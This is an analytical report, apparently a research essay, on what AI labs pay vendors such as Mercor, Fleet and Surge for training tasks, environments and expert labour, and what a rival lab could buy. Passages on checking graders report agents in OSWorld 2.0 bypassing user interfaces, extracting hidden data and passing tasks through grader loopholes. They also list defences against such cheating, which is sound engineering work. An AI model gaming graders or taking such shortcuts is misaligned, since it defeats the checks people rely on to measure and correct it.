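Vendors' accounts are a good test of the reported budgets, because what labs pay vendors becomes the vendors' revenue. The best figures are for Mercor, which recruits professionals to write tasks and judge models' work. The Information obtained a financial document from the company in July 2026, and the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) summarised The Information's report in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*.

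Mercor earned $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of it, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that develop AI models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. By June it was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year, and it expected to reach $2.8 billion by December.

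(The summary also gives growth of 70% on the same period a year earlier, which can't easily be right. It would put the first half of 2025 at about $360 million and leave less than $255 million for the second half, when the market was growing quickly. The comparison may be with the previous six months.)

These revenues make the larger budgets look plausible. Model developers paid Mercor more in six months than OpenAI had expected to spend on training data in all of 2024. If OpenAI accounted for a third of Mercor's sales to model developers, it would be paying Mercor about $370 million a year, and a $1 billion budget would leave $630 million for all other suppliers. The one-third share is a guess, but a quarter or a half would also give a believable result.

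Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the contractors who do the work, and their share was roughly $410 million for the half-year. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. At 33%, a lab pays $1.50 for each dollar of direct cost, most of which is contractors' pay. A rival that recruited experts itself could avoid the extra 50 cents, but it would have to find and manage them and check their work, which is what much of the 50 cents pays for.

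Mercor expects its margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At 56%, customers would pay about $2.27 per dollar of direct cost. Mercor could raise its margin by selling the same dataset to several labs, since it pays the experts only once. A rival lab might then pay less for a shared dataset than for one made to order, even though Mercor earns more on it.

Very little of Mercor's revenue in this period can have come from selling application replicas or other environments, because its main business was access to lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers, and it bought the environment maker Deeptune only in July, after the half-year ended. But the experts often write tasks and graders. A lawyer who writes a contract-review assignment and the criteria for marking it has made part of a suite. The same lawyer might spend the next day rating a chatbot's answers, which produces a different kind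 of training data. Mercor has not published the split, so the share of the $560 million that paid for suites could be large or small.

Fleet is closer to a pure seller of environments. It calculates annualised revenue by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so "more than $60 million" means about $15 million in a quarter, and the $1 million of late 2025 means about $250,000. Investors were discussing a valuation of around $750 million, up from less than $100 million in its first funding round. At the June rate, Mercor's revenue was more than 30 times Fleet's.

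Fleet's sales also help to test the $1 billion figure for Anthropic. If Anthropic spent $1 billion a year with 35 sellers, roughly the number that Kourabi and Patel counted, each would receive about $29 million on average. That is nearly half of what Fleet was earning from all its customers after a sixtyfold rise. Most of these companies are small, and few are likely to have sold Anthropic close to that much. If Anthropic did spend the whole $1 billion, much of it must have gone to its own staff or to the large data companies.

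The main gap in the evidence is how much those large companies sell. Barber and Denain report that Surge, Turing and Handshake used to sell mostly human-labelled data and now also sell environments. One founder told them the companies' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a big project faster than a lab could hire for it. All three are private, and the press does not seem to have obtained a document like Mercor's for any of them in 2026. Without their sales figures, nobody can add up the vendors' revenue and compare the total with the labs' budgets.

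Judging by the available figures, labs spend far more on outside experts than on environments from specialist sellers. OpenAI's $1 billion for 2025 covered both, but even Fleet's sales were tiny at the time, so most of the money probably went to experts. Anthropic's $1 billion was for environments, but the industry uses that word loosely, so the figure probably includes tasks and graders. A rival that assumed it covered only simulated software would budget too much for that software and too little for people.

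## What vendors charge, and what a rival can buy

Vendors sell simulated software as well as the tasks that experts write for it, and the software is easier to price. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that a website replica often costs about $20,000. Vendors hire overseas developers to copy the interface of a site such as DoorDash, then sell the copy to labs. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies to train ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates websites. At that price, even 900 copies would cost only $18 million, and a lab can reuse them to train later models.

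One person told Barber and Denain that a high-quality replica of a complicated product, such as the workplace chat tool Slack, costs around $300,000, or 15 times the price of a simple website. The extra money pays for software that reacts properly to whatever the model does. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article about Chinese data companies, a simulated mailbox has to change when the model sends an email, and tasks running at the same time mustn't mix up their data. Many vendors still deliver static material with every step fixed in advance, so a model that takes a different route may get no useful response.

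The cheap copies can therefore be a bad buy. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that most builders just have an AI tool build a buggy website, and that this has produced many useless environments. A rival that budgets $20,000 per replica is assuming that it needs only simple websites and that the copies work.

Nathan Lambert mentions a much higher figure in *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Interconnects, May 2026). He says he has heard that labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI spend more than $10 million on single environments, but not who told him or what the money bought. If it included tasks, 5,000 of them at $2,000 each would cost $10 million, not counting the software. The figure may well be accurate for a large package, but it can't be used to estimate the price of a replica.

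### What a task costs

Several people Barber and Denain interviewed, including a founder who sells environments and a researcher at a newer lab, said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software engineering tasks can cost $20,000, but that is rare.

It isn't clear how much of the environment these prices include. They probably include all of it for coding, but for office work the replica is likely to be an extra cost, so the full cost per task depends heavily on how many tasks share the replica. If a lab buys a $300,000 replica and pays $1,000 for each task, the full cost is $2,500 per task with 200 tasks and $16,000 per task with 20.

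Mercor's Brendan Foody gave a wider range, from $50 to $10,000, in his summer 2026 talk for Sequoia Capital. If a task takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour, he said, it costs Mercor $1,500, and the company adds a margin that depends on how unusual the task is. Some of its tasks take a person up to a month. According to Huxiu, Chinese vendors also base their prices on the expert's usual pay and hours, and they charge more for complicated graders, some of which have over 100 scoring criteria.

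Foody's other method is to estimate what an improvement is worth to the customer and work backwards to a price per task. He guessed that Nvidia would pay $1 billion for a frontier open model. A rich rival in a hurry might therefore pay well above cost, at least until another vendor offered a lower price. Palazzolo argues in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that these vendors have no lasting protection against competition, which should limit their markup.

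Large orders probably cost less per task. Foody said that some frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, his example price for a legal task, that order would cost $100 million a month. Mercor's sales to all AI developers were only about $150 million a month in June, judging by its annualised revenue and the share that came from them. If two labs were each buying 50,000 tasks, the average price could be no more than about $1,500, and even less after subtracting Mercor's other sales. Either the typical task costs less than the legal example or few labs buy that many.

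The closest thing to a public price list is the set of bounties that Prime Intellect offers to people who contribute environments to its hub. Barber and Denain describe what the bounties cover, such as known benchmarks and textbook questions, but not how much they pay.

The Chinese prices from late 2026 are for a different product. Huxiu reports that a record of a real user's behaviour can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $430 at roughly seven yuan to the dollar), and a complete step-by-step record of a work session can sell for about 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). Buying 10,000 user records would cost 10 to 30 million yuan, or about $1.4 million to $4.3 million.

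These records are only raw material for tasks, because somebody still has to turn each one into a prompt, rebuild the software the employee was using and write a grader. Huxiu points out that a recording can't fully explain why the employee made a particular choice, and writing a grader often requires knowing that. So $1,400 for a recording is expensive compared with $200 to $2,000 for a finished task. Part of the reason might be that real behaviour is hard to invent.

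| What the buyer gets | Price | Source and date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica of a simple website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel, January 2026 | Analysts' report |
| Faithful replica of a product like Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain, January 2026 | One interviewee |
| A "single environment", contents unknown | over $10 million | Interconnects, May 2026 | Hearsay |
| Task, several sellers | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain, January 2026 | Several interviewees |
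| Task, Mercor only | $50–$10,000 | Sequoia Capital, summer 2026 | Seller's own statement |
| Record of a user's behaviour | about $140–$430 | Huxiu, November 2026 | Unnamed industry sources |
| Complete record of a work session | about $1,400 | Huxiu, November 2026 | Unnamed industry sources |

A Chinese lab may turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 by varying their form, according to Huxiu. That cuts the cost per item by two-thirds, although the variations presumably teach a model less than new tasks would.

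### Exclusive and shared sales

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive sale costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. ChinaTalk reports that American labs may pay "up to" four or five times more, but this might be the same information repeated.

Barber and Denain don't specify whether their range of $200 to $2,000 is for exclusive or shared sales, and the difference could matter more than everything else in an estimate. A rival that wants 10,000 tasks and takes $1,000 as the typical price would estimate a bill of $10 million. If the $1,000 is an exclusive price and the rival would accept shared tasks, it would pay only $2 million to $2.5 million. If the $1,000 is a shared price and the rival wants exclusivity, it would pay $40 million to $50 million. The highest bill is 16 to 25 times the lowest for the same number of tasks.

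The upper part of the range looks more like an exclusive price. Foody's ten-hour task costs Mercor $1,500 to produce, so a sale at $2,000 leaves a gross margin of 25%. If $2,000 were the shared price, the exclusive price would be $8,000 to $10,000, with a margin of more than 80%, far above Mercor's overall 33%. Kourabi and Patel also observe that most small environment companies work under exclusive contracts, which would make most of the prices people have seen exclusive ones. Foody's maximum of $10,000 could be evidence that $2,000 is the shared price, but a task that takes an expert several weeks might easily cost that much without any premium for exclusivity.

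If the quoted prices are for exclusive tasks, a shared task would cost between $40 and $500. A vendor needs four or five shared sales to earn as much as one exclusive sale, so the premium for exclusivity roughly compensates it for turning away other customers.

A rival that only wants to catch up has little reason to pay the premium for exclusive tasks, because it needs the skill the tasks teach and can tolerate other labs having them too. Foody said that newer labs generally prefer ready-made data. But the rival can't buy anything an established lab has bought exclusively, so it has to commission a substitute. It will pay most of the cost of making that substitute unless it lets the vendor sell it to others.

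### What Chinese labs buy from American vendors

Chinese labs are the best real example of competitors trying to buy what American frontier labs have. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese labs spend half a billion dollars a year on American data, an average of about $83 million per lab. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk dates the Forbes report to 5 August 2026.

The $500 million estimate covers data-labelling services of every kind. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that Forbes gave no separate amount for environments. Forbes also got the estimate secondhand, from two data-labelling entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

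Only part of the total can be traced to particular vendors. Forbes reported that AfterQuery, an American vendor, gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese labs, according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026). ChinaTalk puts that at half of AfterQuery's revenue. Chinese customers supplied about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue, which would be only $40 million a year even at the $2 billion annual rate Mercor reached in June. The two companies together account for about $90 million, which leaves roughly $410 million for Surge, Turing and everyone else.

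Surge would probably have to supply much of that. Its 2024 revenue was about $1.2 billion, according to a Forbes interview that Huxiu cites, so $410 million would have been about a third of its sales that year. Surge has probably grown since then, and its Chinese sales could be that large, but nobody has published a figure. The $500 million is plausible but unconfirmed, and it could be too high.

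There is better evidence that some of the money pays for environments. ChinaTalk saw data showing that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, and an anonymous source at a Chinese lab said the lab buys from Mercor. ChinaTalk named nine American companies with Chinese customers, but EconoTimes cautions that the list doesn't prove all nine sold environments. Surge's website advertises environments "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work". Kourabi and Patel believe that access to Surge's environments played a huge part in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, though they don't cite an experiment.

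The Bosnian edition of Forbes reported in *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* that some of the purchases are ready-made datasets, which may save Chinese labs time on testing different training approaches. Labs can also commission work. Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves, according to Roko's Basilisk.

Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 tasks and used them to train an openly available model from Alibaba's Qwen series. The model's pass rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16% to 27%, EconoTimes reports. At $200 to $2,000 each, the training tasks would cost between about $390,000 and $3.9 million. Any of the large Chinese labs could afford that, but the result comes from a company that sells tasks, and the trained model still failed almost three-quarters of the test tasks.

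Lambert's account in Interconnects seems to contradict the picture of heavy buying. The Chinese labs he visited complained of poor data and often thought it better to build in-house. He adds that bigger companies like ByteDance and Alibaba can have their own labelling teams.

Both accounts could be right because the labs differ. Lambert thanks people at seven labs by name, including Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen team, but nobody at Tencent or ByteDance, the companies whose executives were the source of the $500 million. Huxiu reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all bought more from outside in 2026. It also reports that DeepSeek has created a job for buying data, MiniMax has only recently begun to set up a purchasing process, and Moonshot rarely buys at all. Kourabi and Patel believe Moonshot bought from Surge, which is hard to reconcile with Huxiu's report unless Moonshot has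 since changed its policy.

Chinese buyers have also become stricter. They now calculate the return on each purchase by training with and without the data, and they blacklist vendors whose data is bad. A rival that did the same would pay for data it then discarded, and for the computing time needed to identify it.

Political pressure could make this supply harder to buy. Such sales face no serious regulatory obstacles, unlike exports of advanced chips, according to Forbes BiH. But Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, an American advocacy group, wants targeted restrictions on sales to Chinese developers, according to Townhall. Founders of two competing vendors, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticised Mercor over its Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive denied that it was helping those customers copy American models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.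 Mercor still plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and win more clients there, including Chinese developers, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Restrictions aimed at China would probably not affect an American or European rival.

### What isn't for sale

A vendor with an exclusive contract may also have no staff free to build anything else for a rival. Kourabi and Patel say that almost all the environment companies are at an early stage, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Anthropic is often the first customer. A later rival would find many of the most experienced small teams already busy, although it could probably hire some by offering more.

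Tasks that come from a lab's own users are even harder to obtain. Cursor and Windsurf, another maker of coding tools, have used carefully selected user data to train competitive models without a frontier lab's resources, according to Kourabi and Patel. Google has a similar advantage in office work. It owns Sheets, Docs and Slides, so it doesn't need to build replicas, and its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use these products. Kourabi and Patel think internal politics has so far kept Google from fully using this advantage. Google has also tightened limits on automated copying of products like Gmail, which makes replicas harder for everyone else to build.

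Other companies do sell their users' records, which gives a rival a partial substitute. The founder of a profitable Chinese AI application told Huxiu that when they asked a friend at DeepSeek where models were heading, the friend suggested giving up the product and selling the data. Humanlaya, a Chinese vendor, buys records from bankrupt businesses that had about 100 staff at their peak, because their emails and chats show how a whole company worked. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers in the United States have acquired defunct startups just to get private code for coding environments. None of this data shows how people use a frontier lab's own product, but that may not matter much for ordinary office work and programming.

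Labs also have reasons of both secrecy and expertise to keep AI research tasks in-house, and secrecy matters for less sensitive work too. After Meta invested in Scale AI and hired some of its leaders, several other labs mostly stopped using the company so that Meta couldn't see which data they wanted most. Even if a vendor that serves several labs copies no files, a lab's orders reveal its plans.

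Cost is another reason to bring the work in-house. A lab that spends $300 million a year at Mercor pays about $100 million of that in margin, enough to fund a large internal team. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building such a team to reduce its dependence on Surge, Mercor and Handshake, and xAI has hired its own tutors from the start. Foody argues that a lab can't easily match a big vendor's expert network and software, and notes that the leading labs still use partners. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Kourabi and Patel believe OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic or most other labs, even as it builds its own team.

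Huxiu describes a common compromise in which the vendor finds the experts and tasks while the lab does the final quality check. A rival could copy this arrangement if it had people who could do the checking.

Product partnerships are hard to copy with money alone. Barber and Denain point out that companies like Salesforce know the unusual cases in their own software better than anyone, and labs have made deals with several such companies. A rival can offer its own terms to the same partners or go to their competitors. But some companies refuse to cooperate. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site.

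Anthropic also sends its engineers to work inside customers' businesses, where they map out how the work is done and install systems. Huxiu reports that some financial institutions agree to this because they're afraid a competitor will do so first. Engineers who stay can see how the model's decisions turn out over several months. A training environment can't provide that feedback at any price, because it is a fixed copy of the business.

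A rival would have to commission its own version of most of this material at close to the exclusive price. If ready-made tasks cost $400 and commissioned ones cost $2,000, a suite of 10,000 tasks would cost $4 million if the rival could buy every task ready-made, $12 million if it could buy half and $20 million if it could buy none. No lab has said what share of its suite came from shared products.

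## Expert hours, hourly pay and build times

A second way to price a task is to multiply the hours people spend making and checking it by their hourly pay, then add the margin of the vendor that employs them. If the usual price of $200 to $2,000 is about right, the result should be similar.

### What experts earn

In October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Because the $400 is an advertised rate for one kind of lawyer, most lawyers doing this work probably earn less.

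Average pay is much lower. Labelbox's *An economic report on the human expertise fueling frontier AI* (2025) draws on the vendor's own records from July 2025. Labelbox's experts earned from $35 to more than $125 an hour and averaged $50 to $75. About 20% earned more than $90, and nearly 10% earned more than $120. Labelbox predicted that elite experts would earn $150 to $250 within 18 months, or by January 2027. The physicists' rate is now within that range, and the attorneys' rate is far above it.

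Mercor paid an average of $95 an hour in 2025, according to the recruiting company Pin, which cites Big Think. Mercor may hire more senior people than Labelbox does. Huxiu describes a recruiter offering copywriting jobs at Mercor from $45 an hour. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a page for job seekers, gives a US average of $31 an hour in early 2026, but that figure comes from public job listings and includes entry-level labelling.

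Pay also varies by country. *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for legal chatbots, paid $15 an hour to reviewers with master's degrees in law. That is less than a twentieth of the top American rate, although a Chinese law graduate can't replace an American litigator on American cases.

| Who | Hourly pay | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law graduates in China | $15 | 2026 | Paid, *LexPilot* |
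| AI trainers of all levels, US | $31 average | Early 2026 | Job listings, Mercor |
| Labelbox's experts | $50–$75 average | July 2025 | Company records, Labelbox |
| Mercor's contractors | $95 average | 2025 | Second-hand, Pin |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | October 2026 | Advertised, PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | October 2026 | Advertised, PYMNTS |
| Attorneys | up to $400 | October 2026 | Advertised, PYMNTS |

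Pay can also fall during a project. Nearly all the Mercor workers in Huxiu's article said that requirements grew while the time allowed and pay shrank. One of them, a writer called Katya, joined a project almost identical to her first, but the tasks were harder and it paid $8 an hour less. Advertised rates for rare specialists are rising, but some vendors are demanding more work for less pay from people who are easier to replace.

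At Mercor's recent margin, a lab pays about $1.50 for each dollar that goes to contractors, so a contractor paid $95 an hour costs the lab about $143, and one paid $400 costs $600. Other vendors may charge more or less.

### How many hours a task takes

The most direct evidence comes from a retail specialist who wrote tasks for one of Mercor's clients. Her job was to find assignments the model failed, such as building a dashboard for managing stock. She told Huxiu that the time allowed per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. At the average pay of $95 an hour, the labour cost of one task would have fallen from $760 to about $330.

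Researchers who build benchmarks sometimes publish more detail. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda et al., 2026) tested whether AI judges can tell successful computer work from work that only looks successful. Annotators at Turing, a vendor that also sells environments, wrote pairs of nearly identical instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the recordings within a pair produced convincing failures. In one, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone carefully drawing a pentagon.

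Turing reported that each of the 850 recordings took 4 hours to make and 3.15 hours to review, so review accounted for 44% of the labour. The total was 6,077.5 hours, about three times the original estimate of 1,960, because the team added rounds of review.

The recordings last only about 12 minutes on average (166 hours divided by 850), so creating a task took 20 times as long as performing it. Nearly all the effort went into inventing the assignment, preparing the accounts and files, and getting a clean recording. The time a person needs to do a task is therefore a poor guide to the time needed to create it.

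*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that search the web, took at least 1,000 hours for 130 tasks, including a grading program for each, or at least 7.7 hours per task. Tasks took less time in *ORCA* (2026), which tests models on translating data science code. A task covering a whole project took about 1.5 hours to write and an hour to verify, while a simpler one took 35 minutes in all.

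Judging attempts step by step takes the longest. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), annotators needed 5 to 20 hours per task to label each step of a model's work on long computer tasks. Most graders score only the result, so few training tasks need this, but a lab that wanted to reward good intermediate steps would have to pay for similar labelling.

| Work | Items | Hours per item | Lab's bill at $143 an hour |
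|---|---|---|---|
| Project-level code translation (*ORCA*) | not given | 2.5 | about $360 |
| Hard retail task for a Mercor client (Huxiu) | not given | 3.5–8 | $500–$1,140 |
| Paired computer recording (Lù and colleagues) | 850 | 7.15 | about $1,020 |
| Web search task and grader (*Mind2Web 2*) | 130 | at least 7.7 | at least $1,100 |
| Step-by-step labels for a long task (*OSWorld-Pro*) | 305 | 5–20 | $710–$2,860 |

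The last column applies one hourly rate to everybody, though the researchers often paid far less. ORCA paid its annotators, who had 5 to 10 years of experience in data science, $24 an hour, which would put their part of a project-level task at $60. Still, most of the column's results fall between $200 and $2,000, the range that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave for vendor prices. The two kinds of evidence support each other, since the hours come mostly from researchers who had no tasks to sell.

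Pay affects the cost of a task more than hours do, because the hours in the table vary eightfold while pay varies about 27-fold between a Chinese law graduate and the best-paid American attorney. At $600 an hour including margin, a 7.15-hour task would cost the lab about $4,300.

### The hours that go into the setting

Most of these figures exclude the work of building the environment. *APEX-Agents* (2026), Mercor's benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, has 33 simulated workplaces, each with about 166 files and between 8 and 20 tasks. Huxiu describes what seems to be the process used to build them. Teams of professionals get email, calendar and chat accounts and act out a business project, such as a mining company deciding whether to enter the data centre business. They produce a hundred or more documents, which another team uses to write tasks that the model fails. One worker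 recalled making documents for 16 hours a day, several days in a row.

Suppose five people work four such days, though both numbers are guesses. That is 320 hours, or about $46,000 at $143 an hour. Spread over the average of 14.5 tasks per workplace, this adds more than $3,000 to each task, well above the cost of the task itself. A rival would clearly want many more tasks from each workplace than a benchmark does, and with 100 tasks the added cost would be about $460 each.

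Coding tasks avoid most of this expense because the project's files already exist.

### Why a training task may take more or less time

Benchmark tasks have become much larger. The median task in the original OSWorld benchmark of 2024 took a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which describes its successor, reports a median of about 1.6 hours. The time it took to build tasks in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to the time needed to build long office tasks now.

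Early benchmarks also spent less effort on choosing what to test. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) points out that some teams had picked tasks from their own browsing history, which favoured the work of computer science academics. It used existing data on occupations instead and chose to simulate a software company. A lab can skip much of this work because it already knows which customers it wants to serve.

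A training task can be cheaper for other reasons. OSWorld 2.0 has only 108 tasks, so a single faulty one changes the score by almost a point, while one bad task among 10,000 in a training suite does little damage unless many others share its fault. Training tasks can also be variations on one another, and the tenth task in a familiar environment takes less time to write than the first. A lab can discard a training task after a few months, whereas a benchmark has to stay useful long enough for people to compare models.

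Graders need more work for training than for a benchmark, because training reinforces any loophole a model finds. The difficulty of the tasks also has to suit the model. GPT-5.5 fully completes 13% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, and every model in the comparison fails all of the longest ones, so a lab would have to rewrite many of these tasks or give partial credit. *OSWorld 2.0* gives partial credit through an average of 27 checks per task, each of which someone has to write.

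For short tasks, the savings probably outweigh the additional work, so a lab could pay for fewer hours than a careful benchmark needs. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, the hours in the table are more likely to be too low.

### What checking involves

The simplest check is to have a second expert solve the task without seeing the answer. Barber and Denain quote a founder who says this matters most when no model ever succeeds, because the task might be impossible. If a model legitimately solves a task, the task is possible, so a lab can limit these checks to tasks with no successes. There will be many such tasks, because a hard but solvable task can easily go 64 rollouts without a success.

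A blind solution takes at least as long as doing the task. Experts estimated that the legal tasks in *APEX-Agents* take 2.4 hours on average and the investment banking tasks 1.36 hours. One attempt would cost a lab about $1,440 for a legal task, with an attorney paid $400 an hour, and about $190 for a banking task, with a banker paid $95 an hour. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark that asks AI agents to turn web research into finished documents, estimates that one human attempt at all 110 tasks would take 330 hours, though the estimate does not come from a controlled comparison. Those hours would cost $4,950 at $15 an hour, or about $47,000 at $143 an hour.

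OSWorld 2.0 had two people complete each task from start to finish and check whether the instructions were clear and whether the score reflected real progress.

The next cost is trial rollouts, in which AI models attempt the task and people read what they did. One attempt at an OSWorld 2.0 task cost about $25 with GPT-5.5 and $72 with Claude Opus 4.8. Measuring the pass rate with 64 attempts would therefore cost about $1,600 per task with GPT-5.5 or $4,600 with Opus, possibly more than the human labour. These are probably customer prices, so a lab running its own model would pay less. Using MiniMax M3 would cut the cost of 64 attempts to about $150, but it completes fewer than 5% of the tasks, so it would be a poor test of whether a strong model can find a loophole. Mechanize's figure for a coding rollout in 2025 was $1.50, so high rollout costs are mainly a problem for long office tasks.

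Builders find graders that reward the wrong thing by reading the models' attempts. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route also passes. A builder who spots this has to change the grader, run the models again and read the new attempts. In 216 attempts by two strong models, the agents also bypassed the interface a user would see in about a third of the tasks, and extracted hidden data from the application in about 14%. Somebody has to decide whether each shortcut is legitimate.

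Several defences cost little once a builder knows about them. A.Team's *How to staff the engineering under an RL roadmap*, a guide from a company that supplies engineers, recommends running the grader where the model can't edit it, changing the inputs between attempts and keeping some test cases hidden. It also recommends a quick automatic check, after every change to a task, that a known solution passes and a program that does nothing fails. It adds that environments break over time as other people's software changes, so a lab has to keep running such checks on a finished suite.

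According to A.Team, senior engineers, unlike mid-level ones, spend about an hour trying to cheat each grader they finish. If the vendor's margin is the same as Mercor's, that hour would cost the lab about $180 for an engineer paid $120 an hour. This seems worth the money for a grader that will be exposed to cheating across thousands of rollouts.

### Supervising the people who write tasks

Labs pay vendors partly to make sure that humans do the work, and vendors ban contractors from using AI because the lab is paying for knowledge that its model lacks. But the retail specialist whose time per task fell to three and a half hours stopped the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to make her prompts harder. She then asked another chatbot to make them look less like AI writing. A rival that buys tasks made under the same time pressure might be paying expert rates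 for chatbot output.

Time pressure also makes the reported hours unreliable. Another Mercor contractor, Chris, told Huxiu that he read instructions with the monitoring software switched off and kept working unpaid when he went over the time limit. The true hours per task in that project were higher than the recorded ones. The lab didn't pay for the extra hours, but a rival that used employees would.

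Vendors may also have to start paying workers for time spent waiting for tasks, which would presumably raise the vendors' prices. The Turkish news site bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and misclassifying workers as contractors, and that Surge faces similar lawsuits.

Supervisors are in short supply. A communications specialist told bianet that her team leads rarely answered questions about broken tasks or changing guidelines, and that some posted notes telling people not to message them. Reviewers for *OSWorld-Pro* were good at pointing out particular mistakes, but found it hard to give complete feedback on work that had taken someone else up to 20 hours.

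### How much finished work turns out to be faulty

The AgentHorizon recordings provide an unusually clear defect rate. Each of the 850 should have shown a person correctly following an instruction that the annotators had written themselves. After an initial quality review and a second look at the evidence, 462 were still in doubt. Further review saved 135 of them, and the team dropped the other 327, or 38% of the total, because it couldn't resolve the concerns. This happened even though the annotators were professionals working for an experienced vendor and AI was banned from the process.

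This was a strict standard, and a rejected recording isn't necessarily wrong. The team could still use all 850 recordings as examples of failure by pairing them with the wrong instruction. But a buyer who needed only correct demonstrations would have got 523 for 6,077.5 hours, or 11.6 hours each. That is about five times the original estimate of 2.3 hours per recording, and at $143 an hour it comes to about $1,660 per demonstration.

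Graders written by software also often fail, with only 76% correct in a small sample from Chae and colleagues. The two rates measure different things, but they suggest that a rival should expect to reject or repair at least a quarter of a first delivery.

AI judges can do some of the checking for much less money. Lù and colleagues found that the best one, GPT-5.5 with tools for inspecting the recording, cost about 40 cents per recording, compared with roughly $300 for 3.15 hours of human review at $95 an hour. On the harder half of the benchmark, it rejected 90% of the bad recordings but also 28% of the good ones. A vendor with 100 of each would keep 72 good recordings and 10 bad ones, so about one in eight of those kept would be bad.

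The judges were also bad at identifying unwanted side effects, such as when someone completes the requested work but also posts it to a company-wide channel. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled fewer than a quarter of these cases. Newer models may do better, but for now an AI judge is most useful for deciding which work a person should look at first.

### Whether money shortens the calendar

Hiring people to write tasks is quick. Katya's second offer from Mercor arrived on a Sunday evening, and the introductory call was due to start 45 minutes after she signed. bianet reports that one lab's project tripled its workforce partway through, after which contractors sat refreshing their screens because others claimed every new task within seconds. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $760 million to about $2 billion in four months. That growth doesn't show that the tasks were good, but there is clearly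 no general shortage of people willing to do the work.

If Mercor takes in $2 billion a year and pays two-thirds of it to contractors at $95 an hour, it buys about 14 million hours of work a year. A suite of 10,000 tasks at 7.15 hours each needs 71,500 hours, or about two days of that workforce's time. Most of those people wouldn't have the right skills, though, and Mercor has other customers. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, which would average about nine hours per person. Many have other jobs, so a 20-hour task could take one of them two weeks.

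Building a similar network from scratch would be slower. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants, according to bianet. At that rate, a rival would have to screen 50,000 to 100,000 people to find 1,000 experts. A rival that wanted to move quickly would use a vendor that has already done this screening.

One founder told Barber and Denain that finding the experts "isn't that hard" compared with managing them and controlling quality. That work takes an unusual mix of skills. The people doing it have to know the profession, write good prompts, and know from experience where the latest models fail. One researcher suggested that a very heavy user of an AI coding tool might be better at this than an AI researcher.

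Adding contractors speeds up only part of the work, as a hypothetical schedule shows. A rival wants 10,000 tasks and needs the same hours per task as the AgentHorizon recordings. Making the tasks and giving them a first review takes 59,500 hours, which 2,000 contractors working nine hours a week can finish in 3.3 weeks. The second review takes 12,000 hours, and the rival trusts only 50 people to do it. At 35 hours a week each, they need almost seven weeks. Doubling the number of contractors would halve the first stage, but shortening the second review to about three and a half weeks would require twice as many trusted reviewers.

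A rival may not be able to double its number of engineers quickly. A.Team says that once teams have more than about a dozen engineers, they run short of people who can take charge of a group of environments, and that such leaders usually emerge after a few months of working on the environments. It adds that short contracts make the shortage worse because people leave just as they have learned how everything works. A.Team benefits from this argument because it sells longer engagements with named engineers. It also claims that it put 45 senior engineers to work on one project within a week, and that some of them later became team leaders.

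Extra money also can't easily shorten repairs. Rollouts for different tasks can run at the same time on more computers, and different experts can write blind solutions in parallel. But a builder can't fix the second loophole in a grader until the models have been run against the first repair and someone has read the results. If each round takes a week and a difficult task needs five rounds, its repairs take five weeks, no matter how many other tasks are in progress.

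Delays at the lab can waste more time than any of this. Katya's first project paused two days after she started and then ended without warning. Another contractor, Mimi, heard for five weeks that her project was about to start, and when it did, the requirements had grown. A rival that keeps changing its criteria for a good answer will have the same trouble, and may pay for work it no longer wants.

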